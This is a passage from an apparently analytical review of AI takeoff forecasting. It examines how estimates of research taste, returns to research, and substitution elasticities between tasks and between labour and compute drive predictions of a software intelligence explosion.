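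The difference between the two scales also affects the singularity. At nine standard deviations, one more standard deviation raises taste by about 55% on the exponential scale and 10% on the linear one. On the linear scale, m would therefore be about a fifth as large in terms of doublings, and an explosion that began within the human range could die out above that range.

The modellers replied that the model caps taste, so it grows more slowly than an exponential in practice, and that an exponential is a good approximation near the human range. They had also asked 12 people how much better the best researchers are than those at the 90th and 50th percentiles. If taste is exponential, the gain per standard deviation should be the same over both distances. The median ratio between the two gains was 1.01 assuming respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 assuming 100. If taste rose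 linearly, the ratio would have been below 1, or around 0.7 with gains measured in logarithms. The survey therefore supports an exponential for human researchers, though it can't show what happens beyond the best of 1,000 people. The modellers advised taking it with "a huge grain of salt."

Kwa also suspected that the best researchers matter more than they count for in the model, because they set the direction for everyone else. The model averages taste across the company. The modellers had meant to change this but ran out of time.

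### Measuring taste directly

By August 2026 the modellers had seen early results from a test of research taste. Lifland then raised the ratio between top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4, and the speed at which AI gains taste from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Halstead, who was choosing parameters for the first time, used 4.35 and 2.69. Kokotajlo kept a ratio of 4, which was close to the others' new values, and a speed of 3, which was already above theirs.

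P-Zero Research created the test, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported the full results in October. Twenty AI models were given eight problems from AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, writes the code so that the tested model's programming skill doesn't affect the score. Each attempt can use 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem became the baseline.

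The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 chip-hours to reach a score and the AI needs 10, the AI's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), for about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced a borrowed parameter in the AI Futures Model with the recent measured trend, the model's estimated chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid 2030 to late 2028.

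However, the result depends on what is measured. Final scores relative to the experts, ignoring how quickly the models reached them, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings, then the compute multiplier, which doubles 4 times a year, gives an m of 1.2, while final scores, which double 0.8 times a year, give 0.25. The same experiment therefore yields one m above Kwa's range for β in the smaller model (0.3 to 1) and one below it. The compute multiplier is closer to taste as defined in the AI Futures Model, but the final scores are a reason not to treat 88% as settled.

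*TasteVal* also keeps the human scale. Its baseline is the best of about three experts, not a median researcher. If the experts were typical of the model's researchers, the best of three would have about 1.4 times the median taste, and Opus 5.5 would have about 3.3 times, almost as much as the model's top researcher. Lifland and colleagues got a lower figure in November, when AI's taste in September typically equalled a median researcher's in the simulations that matched METR's estimate of current progress. In their simple extrapolation of taste, which ignores further speed-up from automation, AI still matches the best human researchers by July or September 2027.

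The disagreement may come partly from the kind of problem tested. The tasks in *TasteVal* have clear scores and quick feedback, and the researcher doesn't choose the problem. Results are less impressive on tests that involve choosing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning et al., 2026) had models write research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark scores models on how well their judgements of research proposals agree with those of experienced AI safety researchers. Because both tests use people as the standard, they could undervalue an AI whose ideas were better than the researchers'.

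Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. If AI research is similar, *TasteVal* measures the part of taste that AI is best at. The AI Futures Model uses one number for both parts, so a modeller who takes that number's growth rate from *TasteVal* still assumes that AI will learn to choose problems as fast as it has learned to design experiments.

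## Past returns to research as an estimate of AI's returns to research

Almost every model of AI takeoff uses Jones's law to turn research effort into progress, and Kwa's first equation is a version of it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the law as:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of a technology, such as the number of computations a chip performs per dollar. I is research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers or the money spent on them, and θ is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast, but if λ is 0.5, it makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β sets how much harder progress gets as the technology improves. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves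 the growth rate that a given amount of effort produces.

In human research the two effects can balance. If effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. This ratio, called r, is the returns to research. When λ is 1, r is also roughly the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

### When progress accelerates

The balance changes when AI does the research. With a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort becomes proportional to A. Replacing I with A in the law gives:

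growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty of research outweighs the improvements and progress slows. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reach the same condition for AIs that become more capable instead of cheaper to run. To do so, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to software quality, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

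Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with a single AI that writes one paper a month. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AIs, and the first doubling takes two papers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and in the model infinitely many fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but the number of papers needed grows faster than the workforce only in the first.

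Progress can be fast even below the threshold. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, a gain Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to AI's current yearly gains from software, hardware and spending combined.

Two current models that use this law fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For full automation, Kwa's ranges for METR's model give a central r of about 0.3 and a maximum of 1.2. With software alone, progress would therefore almost always slow down, and it stays fast in that model largely because compute keeps growing. Forethought's central value is 1.2, which is enough for software progress to accelerate without more chips.

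### Borrowing from other technologies

The best-known measurements of these exponents come from fields other than AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied computer chips, crops, medicine and the US economy. It defined research productivity as the growth rate of the technology divided by the effective number of researchers, and found that it was falling sharply in each case. Doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) put the fall in chip research productivity at about 6.8% a year.

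The chip figures imply high returns to research, although they sound like evidence against an intelligence explosion. If λ is 1, research productivity falls β times as fast as the technology grows. Chip density that doubles every two years grows by about 35% a year, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, and r is about 5. Density rose by a factor of millions over the same decades in which the number of researchers had to rise 18-fold.

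Davidson's 2023 model used the law for both hardware and software. Eth and Davidson report that Davidson estimated r at about 7 for hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both figures may be too high, because the calculation counts gains from manufacturing experience and economies of scale as gains from research.

The estimate for the whole economy is much lower. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives 0.32. Using the economy-wide estimate instead of the one for chips would change a modeller's forecast from explosive AI progress to fading progress.

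Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the economy-wide data and got an r of about 0.25, but they doubt that the data show much. Bloom and colleagues had estimated the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of higher education. The resulting series has a correlation of 0.974 with productivity, so nearly seven decades of data separate λ from β only about as well as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that adding researchers has no effect.

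Whether research has become "harder" also depends on how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that 25 doublings have made chips about 32 million times as dense, and questions why exponential growth should be treated as the normal case. If progress is measured by density added instead of percentage growth, each researcher now achieves far more than a researcher did in 1970.

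### Borrowing from other software

Using data on software avoids the comparison with chips and crops. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The table also includes their estimate for the US economy and Davidson's for hardware.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if more researchers help at all |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
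| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Graphics chips | About 5 | None given |
| Computer hardware, long run | About 7 | None given |

The ranges cover the middle 90% of the probability. Among the five kinds of software, only satisfiability solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, have a range entirely above 1. That estimate is the highest for software and also the least direct. According to its source, algorithms have contributed at least as much to progress as hardware has. Erdil and colleagues turned this into a number by giving the algorithms the classic doubling time of Moore's law, two years, so the estimate's rate of progress comes from chips.

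Chess has the best data, with 255 measurements of the program Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in its rating into equivalent savings in compute, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and research effort by 23%, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. But fitting the full law to the individual measurements gives 0.83. The other four software estimates can't be checked this way because each is based on a single average growth rate. The chess estimate also measures effort by the number of test runs completed by computers, not the number of people working on the program, so it may be a poor guide to what extra researchers would add.

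Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from the estimate of r for computer vision, because that field is closest to modern AI. They raise it by up to a factor of two to account for methods that improve a model after its main training, and perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had increasing amounts of compute for their experiments, and they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion with fixed hardware at 30% to 60%. As a rough check, they also looked at algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while computing jobs and degrees grew by about 7% a year, so r would be 4.

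*GATE* uses the same research. It takes an r of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' results for fields such as vision and chess, assumes a λ of 0.4, and divides λ by r to get a β of 0.32.

The most recent estimates are similar. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the 90% ranges were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below the threshold. Eth and Davidson mention a preliminary analysis at Epoch AI that suggests r is at least as high for language models as for computer vision. Nobody seems to have published a firm estimate for frontier models, and counting the researchers would be difficult. Too narrow a count leaves out researchers in neighboring fields whose ideas also helped, and the number of researchers in a young field grows quickly because it starts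 near zero.

Vision data also measure efficiency in training, whereas the derivation concerns efficiency in running models, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute each one needs while working. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a model that is Z times smaller takes Z times less compute to run but Z² times less to train. If all progress came from shrinking models in this way, an r of 1.4 for training would mean an r of only 0.7 for running them, which is below the threshold.

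The evidence suggests that the real difference between efficiency in use and efficiency in training is smaller. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that image classifiers doubled their efficiency every 15 months in use and every 16 months in training. A company can also use better training methods to build a more capable researcher instead of a cheaper one. But an r of 1.4 is close enough to 1 that even a moderate difference could change the result.

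### Borrowing from human researchers

Even perfect data on frontier models would come from a period when people did most of the research and their numbers grew gradually. At the 5.15% a year in Bloom and colleagues' data, research effort takes about 90 years to grow 100-fold. Chan and colleagues estimate that the number of US researchers takes seven decades to grow that much. They expect a fully automated workforce to do so within months or years if efficiency gains continue at today's pace.

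The initial jump could be larger still. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of words, per day. In a test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do work that would take a person a working day. If expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

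The effect of so many researchers depends on λ, which the historical data barely constrain. With Forethought's guess of 0.6, a thousand times as much effort makes progress 63 times as fast. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and with that value progress would be about 16,000 times as fast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes λ to be at most 1, since a value above 1 means that people working at the same time help each other more than they get in each other's way. The 1.40 figure is also very uncertain, since the 90% range for λ in Erdil and colleagues' similar analysis of computer vision runs from 0.29 to 6.0.

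The choice of λ affects the timing even if r stays the same. Chan and colleagues start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, today's rate. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half. If λ is 0.6 and β is lowered to keep r the same, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the same speed-up takes about three years.

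A human field that expands quickly may have to hire people less suited to the work, which lowers λ. Copies of the best AI would not have this problem, and Eth and Davidson expect them to coordinate more easily because they could share databases, whereas people can't share memories. But some problems have to be solved in order, however many copies are available. Chan and colleagues note that the formula implies infinite labour would produce infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible.

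The law also leaves out the time it takes to put an improvement to use. This hardly matters for an economy that grows a few percent a year, but the largest AI training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. In a model that reaches infinity at a fixed date, the generation time has to shrink towards zero, however large each improvement is. Eth and Davidson think training could become much faster. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. They add that companies would have to use part of their efficiency gains to shorten runs, so progress would accelerate less.

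Ord also shows that whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the law's mathematical form. When effort is proportional to A, the law makes A grow in proportion to a power of A, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. If A instead grew in proportion to A × log A, growth would still be faster than exponential but would never reach infinity. Nobody has observed a technology that does most of its own research, so no existing data can show which form is right.

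### How far the record supports the law

Eth and Davidson defend the law partly by pointing to its success elsewhere. It explains why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially, which many rival growth models struggle to explain. Costs in industries such as aerospace and shipbuilding have followed a related pattern, falling by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. For transistors and solar panels, this has continued for decades and over several orders of magnitude. But these curves are based on units produced, and economists usually attribute them more to practice in the factory than to research. Eth and Davidson concede that most of the support is speculative or indirect, and that a mistake here could turn their analysis "on its head".

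The objection from lack of experience is strong, but it applies more to the speed of a takeoff than to its size. Chips have improved 32 million-fold without research becoming impossibly hard, so a technology can improve a great deal while roughly following the law. But nobody has seen effort grow a hundredfold in a few months. Chan and colleagues say that researchers have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year. Testing effort in chess grew faster, at 23% a year, and the law passed a modest test there. A version fitted to the first 80% of the data predicted the rest slightly better than a version in which effort made no difference.

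Much of the other evidence consists of two series that grow exponentially. Such data can determine r but give almost no information about λ and β separately. The estimates of r therefore support the view that software progress could accelerate after full automation, though without much confidence either way. They give much less support to any particular date for a tenfold speed-up, because that date depends on the difference between λ and β.

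AI companies could supply better evidence before research is fully automated. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. As the share of AI labour rises, total research effort should grow much faster than it did when companies could only hire people, and economists could then estimate λ from that growth.

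## Past automation as an estimate of how far AI can replace other inputs

Jones's law treats research effort as a single quantity, although research involves many tasks and AI will take over some long before others. The benefit of automating only some tasks depends on how far they can substitute for the tasks people still do. Most modellers represent this with a formula that economists developed for factories and whole economies, and some also take its main parameter from economic data.

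The formula treats output Y as a kind of average over tasks:

Y = (average of Yᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and ρ is the substitution parameter. If ρ is 1, only the total amount of work matters, whichever tasks it goes into. If ρ is negative, the tasks are complements, and output stays finite even if some of them are done in unlimited amounts. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, output approaches the amount of the scarcest task.

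Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If σ is 0.5 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of machines, firms use 0.5% more machines per worker. The formula is called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function because σ stays the same no matter how much firms use of each input.

Suppose there are 100 tasks with one unit of labour on each, so output is 1. Machines then make 90 of the tasks free and unlimited, and everyone moves to the other 10, which get 10 units each. An unlimited amount raised to a negative power is zero, so the 90 tasks add nothing to the average, and

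Y = (0.1 × 10^ρ)^(1/ρ) = 10 × 10^(−1/ρ)

The first factor, 10, comes from moving people to the tasks that aren't automated. The other factor measures how far abundant output from the 90 automated tasks makes up for scarce output from the rest. If tasks can't substitute for one another, this factor is 1 and total output rises 10-fold. Total output rises about 32-fold when ρ is −2 and 1,000-fold when ρ is −0.5. For any automated share β, it rises by a factor of (1/(1 − β))^(1 − 1/ρ), or equivalently (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ)).

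The only fact about AI in this calculation is that it can do 90% of the tasks. Changing ρ from −2 to −0.5 increases output as much as keeping ρ at −2 and raising the share of automated tasks from 90% to 99%.

### AI as the next phase of automation

The worked case is a simple version of a model that Aghion, Jones and Jones present in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They suggest that AI may be the next phase of a process that began with steam and electricity, "rather than a discrete break." They write that one advantage of this view is that economists can use historical experience to judge AI's possible effects. Other parts of the paper drop the assumption that AI continues this process.

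They make tasks complements to account for Baumol's cost disease. When farms and factories became more productive, their products became cheaper and their share of the economy shrank, while industries that improved slowly took a larger share. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth still settles at a steady rate, and workers keep about two thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks approaches zero.

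Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the same approach to make a forecast. In their model, either machines or people can do any task, and firms automate a task when machines become cheaper. To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector of the US economy and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. In these estimates, the automated share for private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They combined the estimates, which they call a "heroic measurement", with official data on output, capital and labour. They also assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, because what is hard for people is often easy for machines.

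In the March 2026 version, machines in private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little to output, because output still depends on the tasks people do.

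These findings are sensitive to the two inputs that are not official data. Jones and Tonetti chose a σ of 0.3, which gives the 87%, but a σ of 0.1 gives 57% and a σ of 0.5 gives 134%. If firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. The numbers are also still changing. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put the gap at 5 points or more. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that month, attributed around half of past growth to automation.

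The choice of σ = 0.3 comes from studies of how easily capital and labour replace each other. One literature survey argues for an average of 0.3, while two recent studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper bounds on σ because capital replaces labour more easily than one task replaces another. When wages rise, firms can use more machines for tasks they have already automated, and they can also automate more tasks. Spending on computers also suggests that substitution is limited. Chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought enough of it to raise that share. This is decent evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't distinguish 0.3 from 0.1 or 0.5.

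### What the historical numbers imply for growth

With a σ of 0.3, even unlimited automation of a large part of the economy would raise output only modestly. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and making it free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating half of all labour, to represent cognitive work. That half receives a third of national income, and automating it would raise output by less than a fifth.

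That last result assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally good at them, the labour available for those tasks would double, and the same formula would give an increase of 48%. The result therefore depends about as much on the assumption about where displaced workers go as on the elasticity.

For the long run, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. In one simulation, machines everywhere improve as they have in private business since 1950. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In a second simulation, the whole economy improves as the computer industry did between 1987 and 2017. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly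 before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

Jones and Tonetti call the fast case "A.I. as a break with the past", but they also base its speed on the past, using a different industry. In the slow case, the results look the same for 75 years whether machines can eventually do everything or 3% of tasks always need people.

An approximate formula in the paper gives the strength of the feedback:

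strength = (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / economic growth

Growth eventually explodes if the strength is above 1. For private business, growth is 3% a year, the automation rate is 1.7% and human improvement is 0.5%, a value chosen by introspection. The strength is then (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the strength would be 1.3. An elasticity within the range of the capital and labour studies would therefore move the slow case from steady growth to a gradual explosion.

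The elasticity may have changed since March. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post, quotes an elasticity (σ) of 0.2 and 13% growth in 2040 for the fast case.

### Objections, and the case of the Industrial Revolution

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it will persuade people who expect rapid growth. Almost nothing in the model is specific to AI, and a growth economist would have recognised its components ten years ago. One objection is that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas companies have strong reasons to work on the tasks that hold them back. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so AI research can't speed up AI research in particular. And AI may change how research is done,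 for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Parameters fitted to the past forty years would then no longer apply.

Coey also questions the strict division between people and machines. If AI helps a nurse or an electrician without replacing them, people get better at the tasks that hold back growth, and the model's figure of 0.5% a year for human improvement is too low. This seems the most damaging objection, because so much of the model's slow growth comes from that figure. The objections concern how long the scarce tasks stay scarce, though, and none of them shows that σ is wrong.

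Bayesian Investor makes a similar but bolder argument, that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to reach that point around 2030, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's simulations once machines can do everything. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones states the condition as automating the vast majority of the weak links. But the elasticity would still matter after that if something else, such as energy, became the scarce input, and Bayesian Investor expects such limits.

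*Explosive growth from substitution* argues that the Industrial Revolution was itself explosive growth, caused by technology that replaced land, which had been a bottleneck. It relies on a 2025 model of the British economy by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. After 1750, population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly. In the old economy this would have made land scarcer and driven up rents, but rents hardly rose, probably because coal and steam power replaced energy that had come from fields and forests.

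An economist in 1700 who estimated how easily other inputs could replace land would have had no data on steam engines. The estimated elasticity could have been correct for that economy and still useless for predicting the next century. AI could make a similar estimate for labour obsolete.

But the parallel has weaknesses, several of which the essay points out. Labour has far more uses than land ever had, and its share of income had not fallen much in the 2020s. Nobody had seriously estimated how much labour the supply chain for AI needs, from chip factories to power stations, and the essay proposes measuring this. It also predicts gradual growth even if AI improves quickly, because buildings and machines take time to accumulate. The case is a good reason to doubt that a historical elasticity puts a firm limit on growth, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

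### The parameter in AI forecasting models

Coey suggests adding "digital workers" to the economists' model, and *GATE* already includes them. Its automation module starts with 10% of tasks automated. Above a threshold, this share rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, reaching 100% at the full training requirement. For each automated task, the number of digital workers is the compute assigned to the task divided by the compute needed to replace one person.

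*GATE* assumes that replacing a person takes 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. The lower figure is loosely based on software that reads printed characters. The higher one is Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, raised by one or two orders of magnitude. *GATE* therefore uses the brain to estimate the compute needed to run AI as well as to train it.

Digital workers and people are combined in the CES formula. In *GATE*, people can move freely to the remaining tasks by default, but they can also be kept in their original tasks. Suppose ρ is −0.5 and the labor available for a third of the tasks becomes unlimited. The combined output of all tasks rises to 2.25 times its original level if people stay in their original tasks, and to about 3.4 times if they can move.

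*GATE*'s default for ρ is −0.65, roughly midway between the values that correspond to elasticities of 0.45 and 0.87 in a survey of economy-wide studies. In the worked case, an elasticity of 0.45 gives a gain of 66 times, and 0.87 gives almost 50 million. The default gives about 350. (In the full model, tasks contribute only 65% of output and capital the rest, so output would rise about 45 times before anyone built more capital.)

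*GATE* and Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of evidence but reach very different values. *GATE* applies the economy-wide figures directly to tasks, while Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are too high for tasks. Their argument seems right where firms had time to automate more tasks in response to wages, and if it is, *GATE*'s default would be too optimistic.

The substitution assumptions in other AI forecasting models have less explicit sources. Davidson's takeoff model uses a substitution parameter of −0.5 between tasks, and the AI Futures Model uses −2 between coding tasks. Kwa's smaller model allows no substitution between tasks, so automating 90% of them multiplies human labour by exactly 10.

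| Model | ρ between tasks | σ | Gain when 90% of tasks become free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | No substitution | 0 | 10 |
| Jones and Tonetti | −2.33 | 0.30 | 27 |
| AI Futures Model, coding | −2 | 0.33 | 32 |
| *GATE* | −0.65 | 0.61 | About 350 |
| Davidson | −0.5 | 0.67 | 1,000 |

The rows describe different kinds of work, and coding tasks may well depend on each other more than tasks across a whole economy do. Even so, users of *GATE* can choose any value between −5 and −0.2. Across that range, with the same 90% automated, the gain goes from 16 times to a million times.

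The table also exaggerates the difference for forecasts of AI progress, because labour is only one input to research. In Kwa's model, the exponent on labour is low, so ten times as much labour speeds up research by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. The pace of research after automation depends at least as much on another substitution parameter, between labour and the compute used for experiments.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves that second parameter for later research, but notes that experiments could hold back AI progress. Its model treats research tasks as complements and separates two effects of better technology, getting more work out of each chip and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. By the formula from the worked case, only reducing the human share raises the limit on output. If σ is 0.3, cutting that share by 1% raises the limit by about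 1.4%, while running more copies of the same AI does not change it.

### Labour and compute inside AI companies

Researchers need ideas and code, and chips to test whether the ideas work. Kwa combines labour and compute with the Cobb–Douglas form, where ρ is 0 and σ is 1. The AI Futures Model uses a ρ of about −0.15, or a σ of 0.87, which makes labour and compute mild complements.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity σ from the choices of AI companies. In their model, hardware is fixed and AI can completely replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, software progress can explode under the usual condition on returns to research. If σ is below 1, compute limits the total research effort however many AI researchers there are, and progress explodes only if research would have accelerated even with a constant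 number of people, which they find implausible.

They estimated σ from how the ratio of compute to staff changed with relative prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per employee. The data cover wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

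The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which made them look like easy substitutes. The price of compute had fallen steeply, and the companies had bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of research spending.

But a unit of compute in 2024 may not do the same job for a researcher as it did in 2014, because useful experiments may have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured the research input as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest model. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, because the models grew faster than chips became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as they would if they couldn't easily replace experiments with researchers. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a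 negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two results differ on what more compute achieves, and the data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute at only one company in one year, when OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on it as on training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second specification, this assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so the estimate depends only on how headcounts moved with prices after adjusting for the size of training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect either estimate if the true ratio was constant, but if it varied, either estimate could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be "badly wrong".

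The ratio is uncertain even for OpenAI in 2024. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, with the rest going to experiments. They also describe the findings of Whitfill and Wu, who are two of their co-authors, as inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies measure substitution directly by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, but varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people would make it cheaper. It would cost even less to survey managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone achieved little and doubling both achieved a lot, the inputs would be strong complements.

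### Small changes and very large ones

Even a careful experiment of this kind would test a doubling, while full automation could increase research labour a thousandfold or more. The CES formula makes it easy to calculate the effect of such an increase, but small changes provide little evidence about which value of ρ to use. The next table shows the resulting research effort relative to the start, assuming that labour and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed.

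| Labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 1.049 | 1.049 | 1.048 | 1.046 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 13 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 102 | 4 | 1.4 |

No realistic study could use a 10% change in labour to tell the columns apart, but they differ by a factor of more than 20 when there is a thousand times as much labour.

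Whitfill and Wu's condition depends on whether σ is below 1, but the table shows that how far below matters more for the next few years. Any elasticity below 1 limits research effort on fixed hardware. With the AI Futures Model's −0.15, the limit is about a hundred times the starting level, so an AI company could speed up enormously before compute stopped it. With −2, it would gain almost nothing beyond the first tenfold increase.

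The assumption that σ stays constant is also doubtful over such a range. In the companies' data, compute per researcher rose because chips became cheaper. Automation with fixed hardware would lower it, because far more researchers would share the same chips. Extra researchers might at first save compute by choosing experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller scale, then run out of ways to save more. Substitution would then be easy for a tenfold increase in researchers but hard for a thousandfold one. Substitution could instead become easier if AI learned to predict the results of large experiments from small ones much better than people can, and the historical data include neither case.

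Cunningham and colleagues estimate only how much research speeds up when AI becomes slightly more capable, so they don't need a formula for the whole range. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. By their estimates, raising the index by one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, and 1% more research effort eventually produces about 1% more efficiency. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point, and it has been rising.

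An estimate like this can show whether progress is accelerating now, but not how long an acceleration would last. Cunningham and colleagues expect some accelerations to be temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would look fast until the other process accounted for nearly all the compute, and it would be hard to predict the slowdown from measurements taken during the fast period.

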